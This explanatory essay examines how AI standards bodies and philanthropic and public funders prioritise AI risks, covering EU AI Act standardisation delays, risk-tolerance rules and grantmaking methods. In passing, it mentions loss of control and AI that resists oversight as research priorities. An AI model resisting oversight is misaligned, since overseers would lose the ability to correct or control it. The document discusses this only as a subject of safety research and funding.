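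Bronwyn Howell's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024) starts from the same uncertainty but concludes that governments should write rules for particular uses of AI, and rely on compensation and insurance when things go wrong. Howell argues that no risk assessment can prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns how to use AI.

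This works well for harms that are small, frequent and can be put right. A hospital that discovers its AI system misreads one kind of scan can compensate the patients, and every other hospital can fix the fault. But the evidence comes only after a first accident, which could kill millions of people if it were an engineered pandemic.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind about a risk, and whether they expect that evidence to arrive in time to act on it. The answer to the second question is usually yes for hospital software, but much less clear for loss of control. AISI's directors told the prime minister that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls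 for global action* (2026) reports. They also called themselves "highly uncertain" about where AI is heading. Someone who wants proof before acting should be able to name a test that could provide it while people can still switch the model off.

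## How standards bodies set priorities

A company that tests its models has to decide which results are bad enough to act on, and many companies use methods from technical standards to do this. Standards bodies therefore influence where effort goes, both by choosing which standards to write first and by publishing standards that companies use to rank their own risks.

### Which proposals go ahead

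The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies. Under the ISO/IEC directives, a proposal for a new standard needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five participating members must also commit experts to the work.

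This staffing condition works as a triage rule because ISO does not pay the experts. Someone else must cover their time, but nobody has to show that the subject matters more than the ones left out. If five experts each spend one day a week on a two-year project, they contribute two person-years of work, which costs $400,000 at $200,000 per expert per year. A large software company would hardly notice its share, but a small non-profit would.

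The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists many of SC 42's projects in late 2025, including ones on human oversight, incident reporting, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and AI that nudges people's behaviour. No project title mentioned loss of control or biological weapons, but the list leaves out many purely technical projects, and planned guidance on generative AI could cover either subject.

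In Europe, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) develops AI standards. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set it up in 2021. National bodies can consult on a proposal in their own countries. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, for example, invited British comments on a guide to the AI Act's standards. JTC 21 then votes on the proposal, and a Technical Board above it controls the overall programme.

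### What the Commission ordered

The European Commission can request standards to support a law. It reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This makes the Commission's requests hard for the standards committee to postpone.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked for standards on ten subjects for the AI Act. It replaced a 2023 request after CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays. All ten subjects had the same deadline, 31 August 2025, which was ten weeks away. The Commission thus chose the subjects the committee would work on but did not rank them.

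The Technical Board did set one priority. On 30 September 2025 it paused registration of new proposals not directly linked to the request until the requested standards had been through public consultation. The board could have adopted this rule earlier. That autumn JTC 21 was consulting the public on competence requirements for professional AI ethicists while its working group was still settling objections to the draft on risk management.

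All ten subjects concern high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and legislators have since postponed the rules for those systems. None covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose developers can use the Code of Practice instead.

### One standard finished, most of them late

The committee finished the ninth subject on the list, quality management, first. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Official Journal cited it on 14 October.

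| Subject | Place on the Commission's list | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 1 | Draft finished December 2025, still a draft in July 2026 |
| Datasets | 2 | First working draft expected December 2025 |
| Logging | 3 | International ballot due to open November 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | 8 | Draft with the Commission for preview in November 2025 |
| Quality management | 9 | Published July 2026 |

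ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, gives the July status of the risk management draft. One working group was responsible for both risk management and quality management, so the difference in progress was probably due to the subject. Quality management mostly concerns responsibilities, records and procedures, which companies already have for other products, and the group agreed on that text unanimously. Risk management requires people to agree on what counts as a risk and how to judge it. As a result, companies can now follow a European standard for organising their work on AI, but not yet one for assessing the risks.

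In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on delayed standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. If a draft did well in the public consultation, it could skip the final vote, and the committee would address the comments in the next version. CMS, a law firm, reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus.

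The delay also changed the law. According to the ETUC newsletter of December 2025, the Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules should apply only once standards and other support were in place. That would have given a committee that includes experts from regulated companies some influence over when the law applied to those companies. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, but the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cite the late standards as one reason for postponing the rules. Fixed dates are the better choice, though companies have now seen that late standards can postpone a law.

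The same regulation requires the Commission to request further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and older safety laws. A European standard on catastrophic AI risks would have to compete with those standards for the same experts.

### Who supplies the experts

Nobody outside the committee can say exactly whose interests its members represent. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory (2025), a group that investigates corporate lobbying, that more than 200 experts were registered but that it had no official breakdown. It thought civil society was better represented than in the work on other safety laws. The Commission also faced questions about a plenary meeting that Microsoft and Ireland's standards body hosted at Microsoft's Dublin office.

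Hosting a meeting is weak evidence of influence, and committees need industry experts to write workable standards. Industry is more likely to skew priorities through which projects its people volunteer for. A company has good reason to send staff to a project that affects its products, but little reason to propose a strict limit on those products.

A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish the committee's membership or the interests its members represent. The Commission answered that participants share the minutes and attendance lists among themselves, and cited data protection and copyright as reasons not to publish the minutes. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the issue in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), issued on 27 November.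 Publishing employers' names would take almost no effort and would let outsiders see which subjects attract experts.

### How companies rank risks under the standards

Four documents dominate risk management for AI. Three come from ISO, two of them jointly with IEC, and the fourth is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Document | What it is | How an organisation sets priorities | Who sets the tolerable level of risk |
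|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | General guidance on managing any risk | It compares each risk with criteria chosen beforehand | The organisation, in light of its objectives |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance applying ISO 31000 to AI | The same way, with AI-specific sources of risk and a wide range of affected people | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI, which auditors can certify | It ranks risks for treatment and also assesses effects on people and society | The organisation, which must set criteria for acceptable risk |
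| NIST framework | Voluntary guidance | It deals most urgently with the highest risks in each context | The organisation, within any legal limits |

Saeri and colleagues interpret ISO 31000 as advice to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then divide effort in proportion to expected harm. This approach would ignore how much of each risk the effort could remove, which the expected-harm rule takes into account.

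NIST comes closest to setting a limit on risk. Its framework advises organisations to safely stop developing or deploying a system when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks sufficiently. But each organisation judges for itself whether such risks are present. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a limit either, because it covers a company's management system rather than the level of risk it accepts. A company that tolerated a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and one that tolerated 1 in 1,000,000 could in principle both pass.

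### When outsiders bear the harm

Letting an organisation set its own risk limit makes sense when it bears the loss, as when a retailer decides how much stock it is willing to lose to theft. But catastrophic AI risks fall mostly on people who have no part in the decision.

Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. A safeguard that cost $200 million a year and halved the chance of damage would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year, but the company's own expected loss by only $25 million. The company could therefore follow ISO 31000 carefully, measure its risk correctly and still reject the safeguard.

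Regulators in other industries set the limit themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Between those figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

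ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include gains as well as losses. The European Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC instead defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The difference matters because a fine is a risk under ISO 31000, while the EU definition covers the injury, whoever suffers it. According to the ETUC newsletter of late 2024, the definition had caused difficulty during drafting. The Commission also told CEN and CENELEC not to base their standards on international ones that conflict with the AI Act. But it gave no figure for the tolerable level of risk, so the committee has to decide part of that itself.

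### What remains unsettled

Ziosi and colleagues, a group of 29 led from Oxford University, reviewed each stage of risk management for frontier models. They list problems without proposing solutions. Several of these problems concern how a company decides that a risk is acceptable.

The capability thresholds that developers use as triggers measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm, so they don't account for the conditions in which it is used. A model that can help design a virus is more dangerous in a country that does not screen DNA orders, even though its test score is the same. Some developers treat a threshold as a reason to halt, while others use it to decide which safeguards to add. Many developers leave out the safety margin that the EU Code of Practice requires for errors in testing and later improvements to the model.

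Many developers also report marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, which may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect when developers always compare a new model with the previous one. If each model is 10 percent riskier than the last, every release looks like a small step, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times its starting level.

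There is also no agreed way to add risks together. Suppose a company accepts any single risk of catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 a year, and its model has five independent risks of 0.9 in 1,000 each. Every risk is within the limit, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 in 220 a year. Some established methods let an organisation offset a higher risk in one area with a lower risk in another, but it is far from clear that less discrimination in hiring could make up for more help with biological weapons.

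### Waiting for the science or revising often

Standards bodies traditionally write down what practitioners already agree on. The Commission's request follows this tradition. It defines the state of the art by "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and does not require it to include experimental research. This caution is practical because a poor test becomes harder to remove once companies have built their compliance around it, and in the EU a harmonised standard also gives them legal protection. AISI had to replace its hardest test of network attacks once models could solve it, so a standard that had named that test would already be out of date.

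Companies keep releasing models while a standards committee waits, and they use their own thresholds, which is how the inconsistencies that Ziosi and colleagues describe arose. ISO has a format for unsettled subjects, the technical specification, which its members review after three years instead of the usual five. SC 42 is using it for red teaming and risks in generative AI. Three years is still a long time when developers release new models every few months.

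The case for waiting to standardise risk evaluation is also weaker than it first appears. Ziosi and colleagues attribute two of their four problems with risk acceptance and deployment decisions to poor implementation and two to a poor fit with established methods. They attribute none to a lack of scientific consensus. A committee could therefore require developers now to state their baseline, threshold, safety margin and how they combine risks. It could keep the tests themselves in a short annex with an expiry date. Legislators or regulators should set the tolerable level of risk to the public, as they do for aircraft.

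Frequent revision would need experts too. After the Commission's first request, JTC 21 took more than three years to publish one standard, so it could not rewrite all ten every year with the same volunteers. The annex would have to be short enough for a few paid experts to update in weeks.

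## How funders choose what to support

No statute requires private funders to cover particular risks, so they have to choose among problems before they choose among projects. Many begin by asking how important a problem is, how much progress more effort would bring (its tractability), and how little others already spend on it (its neglectedness).

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, devised this test. The exact version comes from a charity that gives career advice. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines three ratios:

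- Importance: good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability: percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness: percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels both percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. This is another form of the expected-harm rule. For a risk, importance is *p* × *h*, and tractability times neglectedness is *r*, the fraction of the risk that a unit of effort removes.

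Here are two hypothetical problems, assuming that doubling the money would solve 1 percent of either:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving all of it | 100 units | 20 units |
| Current spending per year | $100 million | $5 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 1% | 20% |
| Share of the problem solved | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Good done | 0.01 units | 0.04 units |

The funder should support problem B first, although it is only a fifth as important as the other problem, because an extra million dollars initially does more good there. That advantage shrinks as spending on B rises. At $20 million, an extra million does about the same good in either problem, and the funder should start dividing its money between them.

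The table depends on knowing what doubling the money would achieve. If the true figure for each problem could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, an extra $1 million would buy between 0.001 and 0.1 units in A, and between 0.004 and 0.4 in B. B could then be up to 400 times better than A, or A up to 25 times better than B. 80,000 Hours considers tractability the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires a prediction while the other two mostly describe the present.

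There is a decent argument that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of a hundred between problems. If doubling the effort solves 10 percent of a typical problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, for the same progress. Few solvable problems are that hard, and few are so easy that one doubling solves them completely. But the argument applies only to problems that someone has a plan to solve, and researchers dispute whether anyone has a workable plan for controlling very capable AI.

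Funders can also change how a problem scores by defining it more narrowly or broadly. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health. Similarly, "screening DNA orders" will probably score better than "AI risk", partly because whoever chose the narrow problem had already picked out a promising part of the broad one.

### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

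Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, most of it from the foundation Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its funding for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The letter does not give a full breakdown by area, so outsiders cannot easily compare that sum with funding for biosecurity or AI policy.

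The increase followed Coefficient Giving's decision in early 2025 that better models had made AI safety experiments more productive, and that the field now lacked money and people more than it lacked ideas.

Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to equalise marginal returns by shifting money between causes until the last dollar does about as much good in each. It now wants to focus less on this. Many of its best grants went to organisations that did not exist until its staff recruited a founder, and it would not have found them by comparing what the next dollar would do for existing applicants. However, creating an organisation takes a lot of staff time for each dollar granted, and staff time is scarcer than money for a funder in this position. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its letter that its AI giving might not grow much in 2026 as a result.

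#### Hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving accepts that many of its grants will fail, as long as a few succeed hugely. Its *Hits-Based Giving* compares a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths with one of the same size that has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Coefficient Giving considers the two equally promising because each prevents 500 deaths on average. In practice, it leans slightly towards the safer one because it suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic.

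One early bet was a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that trained people for AI safety research. The project became MATS, which now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them would have entered the field anyway, so the grant does not account for the whole figure, but it was a very good use of the money.

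Other grants failed. After COVID-19, Coefficient Giving funded advocacy for more government spending on pandemic preparedness, but governments never provided most of the proposed money.

The historical case for this approach relies on famous successes, such as the March of Dimes' support for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. These show that risky grants can produce enormous benefits, but evaluating the approach also requires knowing how many similar grants failed. Success is harder to observe in AI safety than with a polio vaccine, because when a catastrophe is prevented, nothing happens. Funders therefore have to rely on indirect measures, such as how many program alumni stay in the field, which can look excellent even if the alumni's research turns out to be useless.

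#### Worldview diversification

Evidence cannot settle how a funder should compare a chicken's suffering with a person's, or people alive today with future generations. Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, noted in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that some people give chickens essentially no moral weight, while others give them at least 1 to 10 percent of a human's. Work on factory farming is worthless under the first view, while under the second it can look better than anything else a funder could support.

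Coefficient Giving divides its money among sets of assumptions that it calls worldviews. *Worldview Diversification* describes four of them. One favours measurable gains in health and income, one favours preventing global catastrophes, one favours scientific progress, and one extends concern to animals. It gives two main reasons for dividing the money. There may be no common scale for comparing the worldviews, and each has a limited number of excellent opportunities, so a funder that backed only one would eventually fund mediocre projects there while missing good ones elsewhere.

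The page also gives the case against splitting funds between worldviews. An investor who knew which share would do best would buy only that share. A philanthropist also has less reason to hedge than an investor, because a philanthropist can't go bankrupt in the same way. Coefficient Giving replies that it does not know which worldview is best and could not find out by gathering more facts. It says it has no precise formula for the split.

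This method is useful under deep uncertainty because a funder that fixes a share for catastrophic risks in advance keeps its entire budget from depending on one disputed number. In the earlier calculation, a 1 percent weight on a pessimistic estimate was enough to put loss of control at the top of the list. But the method doesn't help a funder choose between pandemics and loss of control, because both fall under the same worldview, and that is the choice people working on AI risk most need help with.

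### Combining several recommenders' valuations

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several people to value each application separately. In 2025 it ran a round for one donor, Jaan Tallinn, with twelve evaluators called recommenders. Each recommender estimated how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do and how quickly that value would fall as the grant grew.

Suppose a recommender has $1 million to give. The first dollar to charity X is worth 10 points, and the value of each additional dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $1 million. The first dollar to charity Y is worth 6 points, and the value falls steadily to zero at $1.2 million. The recommender gives the first $400,000 to X, because each of those dollars is worth more than 6 points there. They then split the remaining $600,000 between the two charities, bringing the totals to $600,000 for X and $400,000 for Y, when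 another dollar to either would be worth 4 points.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process, the donor gives each recommender a budget that depends on how useful the next dollar in that person's hands seems. A computer program calculates the grants, the participants discuss them and adjust their figures, and the program runs again. The donor keeps the final say, according to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.

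An applicant can win funding with one enthusiastic supporter. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $34.33 million in total, of which only $3.58 million, about a tenth, came from an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's valuations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, got $1.6 million, nearly all of it from the three recommenders on a track about freedom and none from the average. The AI safety organisation FAR AI got most of its $919,000 from the average. The method thus preserves strong minority opinions, which the averages in the Delphi study concealed, but it also means that a few people's mistakes can waste a lot of money.

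*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside analysis, estimates that about 86 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 funding went to AI and about 7 percent to biosecurity. The analysis sorted 89 recipients by cause based on their websites. The sorting was rough, but even the lowest estimate for AI was $28 million.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. Half was for a main track, and the other half was split equally among freedom, fairness, climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, at $2 million to $4 million each. The equal split suggests that nobody calculated which of the five subjects deserved more. A track may still receive more than planned, since in 2025 the freedom track's recommenders had the same $2 million to $4 million estimate and recommended $14 million.

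### Public research grants

Public funders usually choose the subject before anyone applies. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from several public and private backers. It offered up to £1 million per project for research on keeping advanced AI under control, so applicants competed with one another but not with researchers studying other risks, such as pandemics.

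ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, practises hits-based giving with public money. It gives a programme director a budget and wide freedom to pursue one idea. Its Safeguarded AI programme began with £59 million to develop AI that engineers could mathematically prove safe for a particular use, such as balancing an electricity grid. Coefficient Giving argues that governments struggle to take such risks because they must justify themselves to voters. Parliament set up ARIA partly to get around that problem.

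### What the Singapore Consensus prioritises

A funder that doubts its own judgement could follow an expert consensus. The best-known one for AI safety research came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 13 countries in Singapore in May 2026. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and of government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. The writers drew up a draft from the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities, then revised it over several rounds of comments. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sort the work into four areas:

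- Risk assessment: measuring how likely and how severe a harm is.
- Development: specifying, building and checking systems that behave as intended.
- Control: monitoring systems after they are built, and intervening.
- Societal resilience: preparing society for misuse and failures. The 2026 edition made this a separate area because prevention had not stopped a growing number of incidents.

The document calls three subjects critical after the past year: misuse, open-weight models, and AI that resists oversight. It also lists urgent research for seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health. It does not rank its four research areas or the seven policy areas, and it sets no budgets. A funder with $10 million would learn what research to ask for on biosecurity or loss of control, but not how much to give to each.

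Casper and Mindermann report that the science on child sexual abuse material is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In both cases, enforcement would probably do more good than another research grant.

The consensus also favours work that rivals can share without losing much competitive advantage. This is a good way to find projects that China and the United States could both support, but it is poorly suited to hits-based funders, who look for research that most experts dismiss and that later turns out to matter.

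### When a few donors shape a field

*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026) argues that Coefficient Giving has too much influence over the fields it supports. Its AI safety giving is at least ten times that of almost any other funder, so many of its grantees could not find a replacement if it dropped them. Lewars recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Lewars discloses running a donor advisory service and a fund that would benefit from more dispersed giving. But the sums support the concern, since Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety alone were more than four times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole 2025 round.

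The contributors to the Singapore Consensus include Tallinn and staff of FAR AI, SaferAI and MATS, all of which his 2025 round supported. Most of the other contributors have no such connection, but donors who treat the consensus as independent confirmation of current funding should allow for the overlap.

More funders would bring a different danger. Suppose each funder has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project and a 50 percent chance of overlooking a good one. If five funders judge independently, the chance that at least one backs the harmful project rises to 23 percent, while the chance that all of them overlook the good one falls to 3 percent. Lewars is concerned about harmful projects getting funded and recommends a handful of large funders who share their assessments. That seems right for most research, where a bad grant mainly wastes money, but it is less clearly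 right for work that could itself be dangerous, such as experiments with pathogens.

Both funders have sought other donors. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the previous year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered some applicants money on condition that others contributed too, and its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommended more grants than Tallinn was paying for. The new donors make grantees less dependent on one fortune, but they do little to vary the judgement behind the grants because they follow the same advisers.

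Lewars expects people who have become rich from AI to give away much more, possibly over $37 billion. This could create several funders of Coefficient Giving's size. But donors whose wealth is in an AI company's shares may be slow to support research or advocacy that would reduce the company's value.

### Measurable work and neglected problems

Critics also worry that funders prefer work they can measure. Coefficient Giving replies that it does not require strong evidence, since this would rule out most new ideas. But it does require clear goals and visible outputs, and it declines projects if it cannot tell what success would look like. Its recent growth in AI safety also resulted from progress in experimental work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended some money for theory, including $165,000 for technical research by a network that studies the mathematical foundations of agents.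 In the same round, it recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders. The difference may well be justified, but a theorist would find it hard to show otherwise.

A problem's neglect can be a reason to avoid it as well as a reason to fund it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes an enormous amount of illness but gets little direct research money, partly because many scientists think it is too hard to slow down. It accepts that neglect is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for ignoring the problem. Companies have one such reason to neglect catastrophic AI risks, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

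In the first example, the formula ranks problem B above A as long as B is at least a quarter as tractable. A funder who sees others avoiding B, and takes this as a warning, can ask whether they know something that should cut the estimate of its tractability by more than a factor of four.

AI safety is also becoming less neglected, which lowers the value of each additional dollar unless tractability rises to match. If Coefficient Giving had been the only funder of technical AI safety, the growth in its grants from $46 million to $157 million would have cut neglectedness by a factor of 3.4. Research would then have had to become 3.4 times as tractable for the last dollar of 2025 to do as much good as the last dollar of 2024.
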